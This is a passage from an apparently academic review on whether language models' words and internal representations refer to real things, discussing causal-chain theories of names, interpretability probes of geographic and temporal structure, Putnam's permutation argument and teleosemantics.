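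Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds. On his imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth because each community had used it for a different liquid. Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they say something false. Their word "beech" refers to beeches partly because they defer to experts. Kripke and Putnam are both semantic externalists, which means they think facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to.

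### From Luke to a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to a model trained on the article that Luke read. They compare Luke's text with a trail that ants happen to make in the sand, which looks like the same sentence but says nothing about Peano. They then ask whether the model's output is more like Luke's text or the ants' trail. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never encountered him, couldn't identify him and has almost no true beliefs about him.
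2. It refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. The ants do not belong to one.
3. People in that community wrote the model's training text, so the uses of "Peano" in it also trace back to Peano.
4. If the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.
5. Models use language in ordinary ways, which is some evidence that they belong.
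6. So, unless something disqualifies models, their word "Peano" refers to Peano.

The argument is a good answer to the objection that a model receives only the forms of words, which can't determine reference. Each "Peano" in the training text has a history as well as a form, and the argument doesn't require Luke or the model to have any information about that history. The fifth step is much weaker, because a system could write like a member of the community without being one. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled this.

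They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Izzy learns to write fluent messages, and most people would probably accept that he refers to Peano when he writes the name. This suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. The case helps less in deciding whether a model belongs to the community, because Izzy has a human mind and can intend to use names as other people do.

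Koch assumes that models have no mental states, but still argues for a stronger conclusion, that names in their output refer to the same things as when people use them.

The two papers also differ in which words they cover. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names, such as "Peano", and words for kinds, such as "water", and don't say how much further their argument extends. Koch extends his to all paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples. "Gold" is one, because it applies to whatever substance the samples are made of, and he thinks "money" and "point guard" work similarly. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that this still leaves out logical words and others that don't stand for anything. For representations of entities, names matter most, and both papers cover them.

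### Does every link need an intention?

Kripke's condition is the weakest point in the argument, because it is doubtful that a model can intend anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and that deference to other speakers can't take their place.

Much depends on what a speaker has to intend. Mandelkern and Linzen consider an implicit intention to use a name as one's community uses it. The required intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. Young children presumably have the implicit intention to follow their community's use, although they couldn't explain what a linguistic community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it too.

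Koch argues that people need the intention to continue a name's existing use only when they first learn the name. Afterwards they use it automatically, and it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. A model meets this second requirement because it has no intentions. For new names, Koch argues that a model's design does what the intention does in people, because developers build models to use words as the training text uses them. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like someone deciding to call an aardvark Napoleon, which a model can't do.

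Green replies that Koch has overlooked implicit intentions. If a speaker told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone when she said "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to Obama. This may be right about people, but it doesn't show that a system built to continue existing uses needs the same intention. Green also objects that models process words as vectors, which people do not appear to do. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that he was describing what developers build models to do, and that models could do it through a different mechanism from people's.

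Green prefers an account of reference that doesn't rely on chains. He borrows J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb can utter it without knowing what it means, and the first word will still refer to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words keep their usual meanings. Koch answers that Austin required people to utter words as words of a particular language, and that this takes an intention. A speaker whose cough sounds like "go" has not used the word "go". If Koch is right, Green's account requires intentions, which models seem to lack.

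Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, no matter who the writer was referring to. The training text mentions Napoleon the emperor and may also mention pets named after him. A model that predicts both kinds of text well continues both uses of the name, so the design Koch appeals to can't alone determine which Napoleon the model refers to on a given occasion. That must depend partly on whether the model keeps the two uses apart, as Sakata and colleagues found several models largely do with the two Georgias.

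Jessica Pepp gives intentions a smaller role in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she holds that human speech gets its meaning both from the speaker's beliefs and intentions and from the language used, whereas a model's output gets its meaning only from the language. On this view, a model's "Peano" can refer to Peano because that is what the name refers to in English. A critic could still ask what makes the output English rather than a set of shapes like the ants' trail. The answer is presumably training, which brings back the question of what training has to preserve.

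In an earlier paper, *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, Pepp (2016) separates the claim that a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it from the claim that thinking of something requires a way to determine which thing it is. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel but may well be thinking of Peano, so he is a counterexample only to the second claim. A sceptic can therefore accept what Kripke showed about ignorant speakers and still deny that a model refers, on the grounds that no one in the process of producing its output is thinking of Peano.

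### Do words refer, or do people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, take the more radical position that words don't refer at all. People use words to refer, which requires intentions and a mental model of the world. As internalists, they explain meaning by what is in the mind. In their view, Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same data. The difference is that the reader suspects Luke meant something by his text.

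Baggio and Murphy think that a model trained only on photographs of ant trails would obviously have no philosophical significance, even if it wrote fluently about historical figures. An externalist can agree, because the ants' trails have no history that leads back to those figures. If a model trained on the same sentences written by people would be different, the natural explanation would be the history of those sentences.

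They also point out that causal chains suit only some words. "Democracy" does not trace back to an object, and it is unclear what "here" could refer to in a model's output, because a model has no obvious location. This limits how much the inheritance view can explain, but it matters less for names, which causal chains suit best.

Baggio and Murphy recognise that denying reference makes it hard to say that a biography written by a model is wrong about Peano, since "Peano" would refer to no one in it. They suggest that a model's output might be about the same subject as a person's words would be, even though neither the model nor its words can refer to it. People could then still check the output for errors. But Baggio and Murphy would have to explain why the biography is about Peano rather than Gödel, and the history of the name is an obvious candidate for that explanation.

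### Libraries and photocopiers

A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no intentions, and even if the page blew into a faulty machine and was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine whether a model's output could refer in the same way. Bibliotechnism is their name for the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The idea that models are cultural technologies comes from Alison Gopnik and her co-authors. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's words can have only derivative reference, which depends on the reference of words that people wrote.

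To explain how sentences that are not copies could also inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with n-gram models, which choose each word *w* on the basis of the previous *n* − 1 words:

P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

If *n* is 1,000, the model in effect copies passages from its training text. If *n* is 1, it picks words one at a time according to how common they are. Each word is still a copy, so "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. But if this model happened to write "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence as a whole would be meaningless, because its words came together by accident. They have similar doubts when *n* is 2. Such a model might write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but only because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote".

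For a new sentence to be meaningful, then, something has to connect its words in the right way. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random one. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful because it keeps the structure of a sentence that someone wrote. Structure is not always enough, since a sentence can be grammatical nonsense. They suggest that a modern model preserves intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the sentence by following the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text mostly writes intelligible text, but it would write gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. A model could therefore write something false about Peano that nobody has written before and still refer to him by inheritance.

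### Names that nobody has used before

New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody used it for him in the training text. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no earlier use of a name could have referred to them.

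On Kripke's account, introducing a name requires an intention. If models have no intentions, a defender of inheritance has to find one elsewhere. The people who rate answers during fine-tuning might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the tasks well enough that the case for saying their new names refer would be equally strong. The user might instead supply it, by intending the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.

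Lederman and Mahowald think readers are the most promising source. On a theory by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, what words mean depends on what a reader could learn from them. But this theory may count too many things as meaningful. Suppose a kind of frog evolved to croak only before rain, and its croak sounded like the word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, even though the frog has not used an English word.

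The designers are another possible source of the missing intention. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks that even ordinary names in a model's output refer because of its designers. He denies that training continues the chain, because posts on the internet only provide data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter what the philosophers meant. He illustrates how design can secure reference with an automated email that a bank addresses to "Samuel", a name Wheeler shares with his son. The email refers to one of them in particular, although no one at the bank is thinking of either. Similarly, he thinks ChatGPT's names refer because its designers built it to give true answers, so a duplicate that came into existence by accident would not state truths.

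But the bank has a record that connects its message to one customer. ChatGPT's designers have presumably never considered most of the people it writes about, so their intention would have to be general, such as that names should refer to whatever they usually refer to. The chain would then still determine the referent. Wheeler also thinks that ChatGPT treats names much like descriptions. This brings back Luke's problem, because a model trained on false claims about Peano could refer to whoever the claims fit. Lederman and Mahowald add that if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's output referred.

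A defender of inheritance could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone and keep the view for ordinary names. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this, but they regard the new names as some evidence that models do have intentions, at least for those who think a system has intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. A compromise may also be possible, since Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name by description. If the words in the description had inherited their meanings, "Marion Starlight" might refer to whoever fits the description. The defender would still have to explain, without appealing to the model's intentions, what attaches the name to the description.

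### From the word to the vector

Suppose the inheritance view is right about output, so that when a model writes "Peano", the word refers to Peano. The vector that helped produce the word might still not refer to him. It would inherit that referent only if the chain continued through tokenisation and training into the model's internal states.

The chain might break at tokenisation. A tokeniser could cut "Peano" into "Pe" and "ano", and "ano" isn't a name. Baggio and Murphy argue that tokens are often not the kind of thing that can have a causal history. Lederman and Mahowald would reply that a model could produce words that refer even if it chose one letter at a time, as long as it reliably combined the letters into words. One could make a similar reply about vectors if the model combines the pieces of a name into one state. The results of Geva and colleagues suggest that it does this in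 the early layers, at the last token of the name.

The next step is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce a loss *L*. The loss is larger the less probable the model considered the correct token:

L = −log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In the simplest form of training, each update moves the weights θ by a small step of size η in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

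When a model is trained on text containing "Peano", the update causally connects the writer's use of the name to the model's weights, which would have changed differently if the writer had put "Gödel" instead. But the update slightly changes a great many weights rather than storing a separate copy of the name, and later updates for other names change the same weights. By the end of training, uses of both "Peano" and "Napoleon" have shaped the weights behind the Peano vector and those behind the Napoleon vector. A causal history that leads back to Peano therefore can't be enough to make a vector refer to him.

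This mixing does not rule out inheritance, since reading a name presumably also changes a person's brain in ways that affect other memories. But it does mean that something has to connect the vector to one particular chain. Spelling helps to do this for a printed word, because a new "Peano" is another use of the same name, but a vector has no spelling. We could say the vector belongs to the chain for "Peano" because that name activates it and it makes the model write what people tend to write about Peano. However, a vector with that role might represent the name, or the way people use it, rather than the man.

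A model could inherit reference more directly from its prompt than from its training text. When a user types "Peano", the model computes vectors from that particular use of the name. Koch allows that a chatbot could inherit a referent from a user in this way, but only for the length of the chat. This avoids the mixing of names that happens during training, but it doesn't show whether the vector is about Peano or about the name.

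Koch also discusses a version of the causal theory that fits vectors better. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that a model's equivalent is its stored data about which words occur near the name. On this theory, a vector could refer to Peano if most of its associations came from texts about Peano whose content was largely due to him. The theory would also allow for vectors with no definite referent. If the cell that responds to both Troy and Helen of Troy carries equal information about each, neither is the dominant source.

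But the texts are also a causal source of the model's data, and a more direct one than Peano. Evans's theory needs a reason to trace the data past the texts to the man. For the word "Peano", the reason is that the chain of uses began when someone gave him the name. Nobody assigned the vector to him in this way. Researchers may label it "Peano" after training, but the label has no effect on what the model does.

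If vectors do inherit their referents, researchers can't identify those referents by studying the model alone. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth train models with the same settings, on texts that happen to be identical. The two models end up with the same weights, so every probe or intervention gives the same result in both. By Putnam's reasoning, the word "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, and if the vectors inherit their referents from the words, they differ in the same way. To find out what a vector refers to, researchers would have to investigate where the training text came from. An externalist would accept this, since a scan of Luke's brain wouldn't show that his "Peano" refers to Peano either.

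## Can the arrangement of a model's representations fix what they refer to?

On the structural view, the Paris vector picks out Paris by its position among the model's other vectors, even though it has no spelling to connect it to one name's chain of uses. Similarly, someone who found a map of France with the large cities shown as unnamed dots could work out which dot is Paris, because only one way of assigning the cities to the dots gets all the distances right.

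### Relation-preserving maps

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines a structural correspondence as a relation-preserving map. "Map" here has its mathematical sense of a rule *f* that assigns an outside thing to each internal state. Let R be a relation between states and S a relation between things. The rule preserves the relation if, for every pair of states v₁ and v₂,

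R(v₁, v₂) if and only if S(f(v₁), f(v₂))

For example, R might be "lies further along direction *u* than" and S might be "is further north than". If *f* assigns each city's vector to that city, the correspondence holds when the order of the vectors along *u* matches the order of the cities by latitude. The two relations can be quite different in kind, since no vector is north of another. Real correspondences are only approximate, so researchers measure how close they are to exact.

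### Colours, places and dates

An early test used colours, which are properties rather than entities. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared vectors for colour terms with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They located each term in that space using a survey in which 51 people had named 330 coloured chips. For the 18 most common terms, they checked whether those for similar-looking colours, such as violet and purple, also had similar vectors.

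They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. At their best layers, the language models BERT and ELECTRA scored about 0.25 when the terms appeared in sentences, meaning the rankings agreed on roughly five of every eight comparisons. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, scored 0.23. The language models had a clearer lead on a second measure, how well a linear probe could predict a chip's position in the colour space.

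Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for an actual map of the world. They used existing Llama-2 and Pythia models and did not train the models on places and dates, although Williams's summary suggests that they did. They entered the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, recorded the activation vector *h* at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe:

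(latitude, longitude) = Wh + b

A similar probe predicted the year each person died. Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on names they had not used for fitting. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death. It was only 0.36 for a separate set of places within New York City, many of them obscure.

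Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the map might come from the probe instead of the model. A model could store only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where each country lies from the coordinates the researchers supplied. To check this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. On an error measure where chance is 0.5, the largest model's error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the country correctly relative to other places, but not in absolute terms. They called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned spatial features, and said it might instead store membership in larger or smaller regions.

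### How much of the map is already in the words

Later work has weakened the case for an internal map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same places and people with static vectors. A static vector summarises which words tend to occur near a word, and it is the same in every context. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the individual words. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article and can therefore distinguish places that share a name.

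The next table gives Barenholtz's results for the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. GloVe is a standard set of static word vectors.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
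| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Language models are more precise about places, but a high R² is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Barenholtz found that a predictor given only each place's country could reach an R² of 0.96 by always guessing the average position of places there. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with true latitude and 0.24 with longitude. When he left out whole continents, the probes failed for every kind of vector.

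The words nearest to place names show that static vectors get their geographic information from words that don't specify a longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities.

Language models may learn more than this comparison shows. Wikipedia2Vec has the advantage of being given the entity that each name refers to, and it was trained on Wikipedia, which was also the source of the list of places. When Barenholtz removed all information about countries from Llama-2's vectors, a new probe could still partly order the places within each country, with correlations of about 0.5, and static vectors accounted for only part of this ordering.

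Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such an arrangement can arise from text. Let Pᵢ be how often word *i* occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words such as the names of months, the association between two words depends only on how far apart the things they name are:

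log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) ≈ C(distance between i and j)

The function C gets smaller as the distance grows. January and February are as closely associated as June and July, because both pairs are one month apart. Word vectors compress these associations into a few dimensions, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the compression places the months on a circle. Up to scale, month number *m* has the coordinates

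(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

The same reasoning predicts a rippled curve for years and, for places, a map whose coordinates can be read out linearly. The predicted shapes for months and years closely match those in word vectors and in a large language model. The circle of months remained in word vectors when the researchers deleted every sentence that contained the names of two months. The use of many other words, presumably including "snow", also varies with the time of year, so each month's position depends on far more than its pairings with other months.

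### From conceptual role to reference

Text therefore contains some of the world's arrangement, and a model can learn it from text alone. This result fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts. But Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts them among those who grant models only inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another. The structural view adds that a sufficiently detailed role fits only one thing. For example, many cities are capitals on a river, but far fewer are also north of Lyon, home to the Louvre and the birthplace of Voltaire, and a model associates Paris with thousands of such facts.

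Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, likewise sees the world models that language models develop as the strongest argument that their words have meaning. He argues that large amounts of text mirror the world, so the models have an indirect causal connection to it even though they have never perceived anything.

Søgaard's main evidence is that separate sets of vectors can be aligned. For example, the vectors for English and French words are arranged so similarly that a program can match them without a dictionary. The program looks for the rotation that best fits one set of vectors to the other, then pairs each word with its nearest neighbour in the other language. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only relations between expressions. He cites similar results for aligning the vectors of language models with those of models that process images.

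The argument from dictionaries is not convincing on its own. English and French speakers talk about the same world, so their words could have similar patterns of use even if each set of vectors captured only how the words are used. Alignment with images is better evidence, because an image model that learned without captions has no word statistics to match. But this alignment still links one representation to another, not to a thing in the world such as a city. Søgaard partly concedes this by distinguishing weak referential semantics, which connects words to some representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, which connects them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind. He also thinks world models are the natural way to fix the meanings of colour terms, whereas communicative chains are more natural for proper names.

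### Three cities, reassigned

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic objection, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if there are enough things, some relation among them always has the required structure. So if we say that the world has a certain structure, without saying which relations make it up, we say little more than how many things there are. The person with the unlabelled map does not face this problem, because they already know that the dots stand for cities and the gaps for spatial distances.

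Hilary Putnam, who also devised Twin Earth, turned a similar idea into an argument about reference. The argument works even with three cities. Suppose a model has vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, which naturally refer to Paris, Lyon and Marseille respectively. Shifting every referent along by one gives a different assignment, in which *a* refers to Lyon, *b* to Marseille and *c* to Paris.

Real distances no longer match the distances between the vectors. But we can define a new relation, distance\*, which we calculate by first replacing each city with another. Let σ replace Lyon with Paris, Marseille with Lyon, and Paris with Marseille. Then

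distance\*(x, y) = distance(σ(x), σ(y))

| Vectors | Distance between vectors | Natural assignment, real distance | Reassignment, real distance | Reassignment, distance\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 3.9 | Paris–Lyon, 390 km | Lyon–Marseille, 280 km | 390 km |
| *b* and *c* | 2.8 | Lyon–Marseille, 280 km | Marseille–Paris, 660 km | 280 km |
| *a* and *c* | 6.6 | Paris–Marseille, 660 km | Lyon–Paris, 390 km | 660 km |

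The last column matches the vectors as well as the natural assignment does, although every vector has a new referent. Adding more relations or properties doesn't help. If the model also marks *a* as the capital of France, we can define a city as a capital\* if σ replaces it with the capital. Lyon is then a capital\*, so the marking is correct. Putnam showed that one can do this for a whole language and keep every true sentence true.

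The argument shows that a match between two arrangements can't rule out that "Paris" refers to Lyon, though it doesn't suggest that anyone actually uses the name that way. Something else has to determine that the distances between vectors stand for distance instead of distance\*.

### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis replied to Putnam in the 1980s that some properties and relations are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Distance is a natural relation, unlike distance\*, which we can only describe by arbitrarily exchanging cities. On his view, the right assignment is the one that uses the most natural relations, out of all those that fit. For the three vectors, that is the assignment that starts with Paris.

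Putnam objected that proposals of this kind only add more theory, which we can reinterpret like the rest. If the theory says that words refer to natural things, we can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" too. Lewis answered that naturalness constrains reference whether or not the theory mentions it. This is a good answer for someone who accepts that some relations are objectively more natural than others. But if Lewis is right, the arrangement of a model's representations doesn't fix reference by itself, because naturalness is a fact about the world and not about the vectors.

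Lewis's reply leaves three problems for language models, one of which is symmetry. The interval between two months is a natural relation, but all the intervals would stay the same if every month vector referred to the following month. There are 24 assignments of months to points on the circle that preserve every interval, including mirror images. Singling out the right one requires relations between the month vectors and states outside the circle, such as a state for snow.

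If location alone determined which cities a model's representations refer to, the best-fitting assignment would probably swap many neighbouring towns, because the probe's predictions are imprecise. Half of its predictions for Llama-2-7B were more than 758 km from the right place, and Paris is only about 390 km from Lyon. The errors may be smaller for famous cities, and a model also associates cities with much besides location.

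The most serious problem is that the candidate referents for the Paris vector are not as strange as distance\*. "Often occurs near" is an ordinary relation between words that linguists study. Lewis's principle can rule out assigning Lyon to the Paris vector, but it gives no obvious reason to prefer the city of Paris to the established use of the word "Paris".

### Exploiting a correspondence

Williams agrees that correspondences are too easy to find for their existence alone to determine reference. Drawing on Nicholas Shea's work, he therefore considers a stronger condition. The system has to exploit the correspondence, which means using it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

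His model case is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strong connections to each other. On several theories of navigation, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal. If so, the rat reaches the goal because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

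Exploitation has two parts. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires that the relations between internal states affect later processing. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some pattern in the environment. The match would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the shades. The second is success relevance, which requires that the system does better at its task because those relations match relations outside it. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain processed those distances, the match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

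This condition gives a partial answer to Putnam. Suppose a driver in Paris uses the three-city map to decide how much fuel to buy for a trip to Lyon. The car gets there because the map matches the real distance from Paris to Lyon. Under the reassignment, the map matches the distance\* from Lyon to Marseille, but that is a roundabout way of giving the same figure, and the driver never goes to Marseille. The driver's causal contact with Paris and Lyon excludes the reassignment. A model that only processes text has no such contact, so something else has to exclude it.

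### From Poland to Warsaw

The Word2Vec arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" also works for capitals. In 2013, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* reported that the vector for "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" comes close to the vector for "Rome", though researchers, not the model, did this arithmetic.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, present evidence that language models sometimes do it themselves. In one task, the prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the layers, the vector at the end of the prompt would have produced "Poland" if the model had stopped there. An MLP then added a vector *o* to it, and the result led to "Warsaw":

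h(Poland) + o → "Warsaw"

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the vector *o* stood for the relation between a country and its capital by adding it while the model processed other prompts. This tended to shift the model's answer from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". According to Williams, adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. In many others, it moved the right capital up the model's ranking without making it the top answer.

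*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a related effect in ordinary sentences. When researchers added a country-capital vector to GPT-J, the model continued a sentence about visiting Belarus with "Minsk" and one about Mongolia with "Ulaanbaatar".

Williams takes the results of Merullo and colleagues as tentative evidence of causal sensitivity, because the same step from country to capital has similar effects from different starting points. This would be hard to explain if the arrangement of the vectors made no difference. But the step might also be a signal to look up a capital, which later layers then do without using the position of Warsaw relative to Poland. The 37% is also a reason for doubt, since a relation that the model reliably used should rarely fail completely. Williams himself calls it speculative that the model calculates the step from "France" to "Paris"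 and applies it to "Poland", and he thinks researchers must test each kind of relation separately.

Gurnee and Tegmark found similar evidence for dates in a single neuron in Llama-2-7B, whose activation follows the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held the activation at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared changed. They used random neurons from the same layer for comparison.

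### The world or the words

Causal sensitivity concerns only what happens inside the model. Even if a model uses the relation between its Poland and Warsaw vectors, that relation might matter because it matches the relation between the country and the city, or because it matches the relation between the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" in text. Williams's rival hypothesis is that the model uses only the match with text. Its states would match the statistics of words, and would match the world only as a side effect, because those statistics match the world.

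When Williams published the hypothesis in 2025, it was mainly a possibility to rule out. Later results from Barenholtz and from Karkada and colleagues make it considerably more plausible, because they show that word statistics match the layout of the world and that this match is enough to produce much of what probes detect.

To test the hypothesis, Williams proposes changing the arrangement of a model's vectors in two ways, once to bring it closer to the real relations between countries and capitals, and once to bring it closer to the statistics of words. The change that improves the model's performance more should indicate which correspondence the model uses. The experiment requires cases where the two correspondences differ. Williams suggests Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital.

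Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did half of this experiment on the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo in *More than Correlation*, which Williams describes. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude, then moved the vector for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the position that the probe associated with its true coordinates. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use the information that the probe detects. But they did not compare this effect with that of moving the vector relative to word statistics, and a vector moved away from Tokyo's coordinates probably also moves away from the vectors of words that occur near "Tokyo".

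The comparison may be harder than the Australian example suggests. "Sydney" may occur near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but "Canberra" is presumably the usual continuation of "the capital of Australia is". A model that matched this second statistic would answer correctly without exploiting any correspondence with the two cities. As researchers include more of the context in the word statistics, fewer cases remain in which those statistics differ from the facts, at least where most writers know the facts.

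A defender of the structural view can reply that the word statistics have this arrangement because of the world. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower matches the pattern of light that entered the camera more closely than it matches the tower, but it is still a photograph of the tower. Similarly, a model's states could represent the layout of cities even though the model learned it through patterns of words. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the history of the states or on their use, as well as on their structure. Use could help only if we knew what counts as success for a trained model, which is disputed.

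### What convergence between models shows

Huh and colleagues (2024) suggest that different models independently converge on the same arrangement because they are all learning the structure of one world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the evidence comes from measuring how similar each pair of inputs is inside one model, doing the same in another, and comparing the two sets of similarities. Huh and colleagues found that larger and better models agree more, even when one processes text and the other images.

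The finding is now less secure. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared. Some remained at a local level, so different models may still represent the same few items as most alike while arranging distant items differently.

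Landau and Keren argue that even strong convergence would not settle what the models' states are about. A state that could be about either flies or flies-or-bees is just as ambiguous if a second model has a matching state. Putnam's reassignment also still works, because one can give the matching states in both models the same new referents. The twin models on Earth and Twin Earth are the extreme case, since their arrangements match perfectly even if their "water" vectors refer to different liquids.

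If two models' representations converge on similar enough arrangements, a program can translate between their vector spaces, as it can between languages. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested whether a translated state also works in the model that receives it. He trained a small network to convert one model's vector for a question into another model's vector for the same question. For three pairs of models, the converted vector was closest to the vector for the correct question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

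He then inserted converted vectors into the receiving model while it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than any of the other 19. When he converted vectors from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, it did in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), and never when he inserted the vector for a different question. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The vectors had no effect in the two pairs where Mistral-7B received them. A vector that translates well therefore does not always work in the receiving model.

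Even in the successful trials, the receiving model typically did not answer the question. A vector for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle moved between the models without its content. The evidence that the content did not move is thin, because he had not planned to test this and gives only examples. These outputs could also mean that part of the content moved, such as the general subject of the question. Even a perfect transfer of a vector for Paris would not show whether either model's state is about the city or about the use of its name.

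## Does training select states to track the world, or only to track text?

A match between a model's states and the world explains success only if we know what counts as success for the model. Teleosemanticists look for the answer in history, and hold that a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. On this view, if training preserved the Paris vector because it carried information about how people use the word "Paris" rather than about the city, the vector is about that use.

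Supporters of such theories want to work out what a state is about from natural facts alone, which *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes as reading content off the physical world. For a language model, the relevant facts would be about its training.

### The frog and the fly

When a fly passes in front of a frog, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. The cells also fire at small pellets. Correlation alone can't explain why this is a mistake, or why it is a mistake for a frog to react to a bee.

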